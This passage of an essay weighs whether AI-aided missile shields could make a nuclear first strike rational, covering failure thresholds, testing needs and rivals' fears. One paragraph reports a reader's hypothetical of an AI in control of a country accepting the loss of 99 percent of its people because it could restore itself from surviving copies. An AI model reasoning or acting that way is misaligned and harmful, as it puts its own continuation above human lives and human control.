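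Running a million simulated attacks provides no evidence about a decoy if every run makes the same wrong assumption about it. If there is a 5 percent chance that the rival has a countermeasure the model leaves out, more runs will not reduce that chance. A very capable AI might think of most of the countermeasures a rival could build, and some are harder to develop than they sound. Wilkening notes that the United States and Britain took years to find countermeasures they trusted against the fairly simple radars of Moscow's missile defense. But the defender would still have to guess which countermeasures the rival had chosen.

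### How much risk leaders accept

Suppose the defender could at least put a number on its doubts. A leader would still have to decide whether the risk was worth taking. If G is the gain from successfully disarming the rival, D is the loss if the attempt fails, and q is the chance of failure, the gamble has a positive expected value only when

q < G ÷ (G + D)

If failure would do 100 times as much harm as success would do good, the chance of failure has to be below about 1 percent for the attempt to be worthwhile. A leader who thought the harm would be only ten times the good could accept about a 9 percent chance of failure.

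Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect most leaders to demand near certainty. According to the interview summary in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026), even a 95 percent effective first strike would not change the stakes. The surviving 5 percent would be about 30 of China's 600 warheads, or 90 of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed warheads. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where every Chinese weapon is. The president could not test the report without starting a war.

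This argument is strongest when the first strike stands alone. In the opening example, a defense that stopped 90 percent of those 30 Chinese warheads let only three through. But if the defense had a 5 percent chance of failing completely, the leader would still be risking the arrival of all 30.

Others think reducing the damage is worthwhile even if some warheads get through. Winter-Levy describes this view, known as damage limitation, as long-standing US policy, though it has less support among academics. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. In some of the best technical arguments for this side, Lieber and Press argue that more accurate weapons and better sensors have made attacks on a rival's nuclear weapons, known as counterforce, much more feasible than they were for most of the Cold War.

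The two sides can agree on every number and still disagree about what to do. Winter-Levy says that how much damage is unacceptable is a political question that depends on the stakes and the leader. A president choosing between peace and a first strike would see the loss of two cities as a catastrophe, but one convinced that a nuclear war had already begun would have reason to use the defense if it meant losing two cities instead of 20. Limiting damage is therefore a better reason to own a defense that might fail than to start a war because of it.

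Some leaders might need less certainty because they care less about their own people. In the comments on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, one reader argues that an AI in control of a country could accept the destruction of 99 percent of its own side, because it could restore itself from surviving copies and rebuild. The essay's author agrees that anyone who cares mainly about the distant future needs a smaller advantage before striking, and thinks an authoritarian government would have fewer qualms than a democratic one. Automation could make this worse, because a state whose factories run without workers depends less on its civilians.

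Such indifference would greatly reduce the testing needed. By the rule of thumb, a leader willing to accept a 9 percent chance of failure would need just over 30 successful full-scale rehearsals, compared with 300 for one willing to accept only 1 percent. A leader who thought failure would be only as bad as success would be good could accept a 50 percent chance of failure and would need about five.

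But even a ruthless leader has things to lose. A rival can aim its surviving warheads at the leader's bunkers, security forces, power plants and data centers instead of at cities. The commenter's AI would be safe only if its computers, and the industry that supplies them, were spread widely enough to survive. The essay also suggests that such leaders probably would not start a nuclear war deliberately, and would be more likely to take risks in a confrontation, for example by making demands that a more cautious government would not.

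### Too doubtful to use, good enough to frighten

A missile shield can be too unreliable for its owner to depend on and still be a threat that a rival has to take seriously. Suppose experts in both countries agree that a shield, combined with a first strike, has a 70 percent chance of stopping nearly all retaliation. A sensible leader would not rely on the shield, given a 30 percent chance of losing many cities. But the rival could not ignore it, because there would be a 70 percent chance that its deterrent no longer works.

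These two thresholds are far apart. In the earlier illustration, a 10 percent chance of being disarmed was enough to justify sabotage, and a 30 percent chance justified attacking a few satellites. An owner who could accept only a 1 percent risk would need to be 99 percent sure that the shield would work. Between 10 and 99 percent, the shield is threatening enough to provoke the rival even though it is too unreliable for its owner to use.

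Lieber and Press made a similar distinction in 2006. They wrote that Russia's leaders could no longer count on their deterrent surviving an American first strike, even though such a strike was unlikely and not guaranteed to work.

China's response to the midcourse system may be a real example. No president would conclude from the system's test record that the United States was safe from Chinese retaliation. Yet if Zhang is right, China built its new silos partly because it feared American missile defenses.

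Secrecy can widen the gap, because the owner's engineers know about failed tests and unexplained faults that the rival may never hear about. Public boasts about the shield may alarm foreign planners more than they reassure the owner's generals. The rival also has doubts, because it cannot test its decoys or anti-satellite weapons against the real constellation. Cautious planners on each side will assume that the other side's untested equipment works and that their own might not.

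A shield that its owner doubts might still help in a crisis. Winter-Levy notes that supporters of damage limitation argue that American threats to escalate become more credible if the other side believes the United States can limit the damage to itself. The owner could therefore benefit without trusting the shield, as long as the rival believed it could limit the damage. But if the rival guessed how little the owner trusted the shield, it could call the bluff, and both governments would then be taking risks based on guesses about a system that had never been used.

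Fear of the shield can also make the rival's own forces more dangerous. Winter-Levy expects a threatened state to drive its mobile launchers faster, cut back radio contact with them or let lower-ranking officers decide when to launch. Each step makes retaliation harder to prevent and an accident more likely.

A rival would probably fear the system years before its owner could be confident in it. The rival can start to worry when the first interceptors reach orbit, while the owner would still have most of its 900 tests ahead. Any new missile or decoy could make some of the earlier results irrelevant. If the rival introduced one every five years, the owner would have to complete about 15 realistic tests a month, without a failure, to regain its confidence before the next one appeared.
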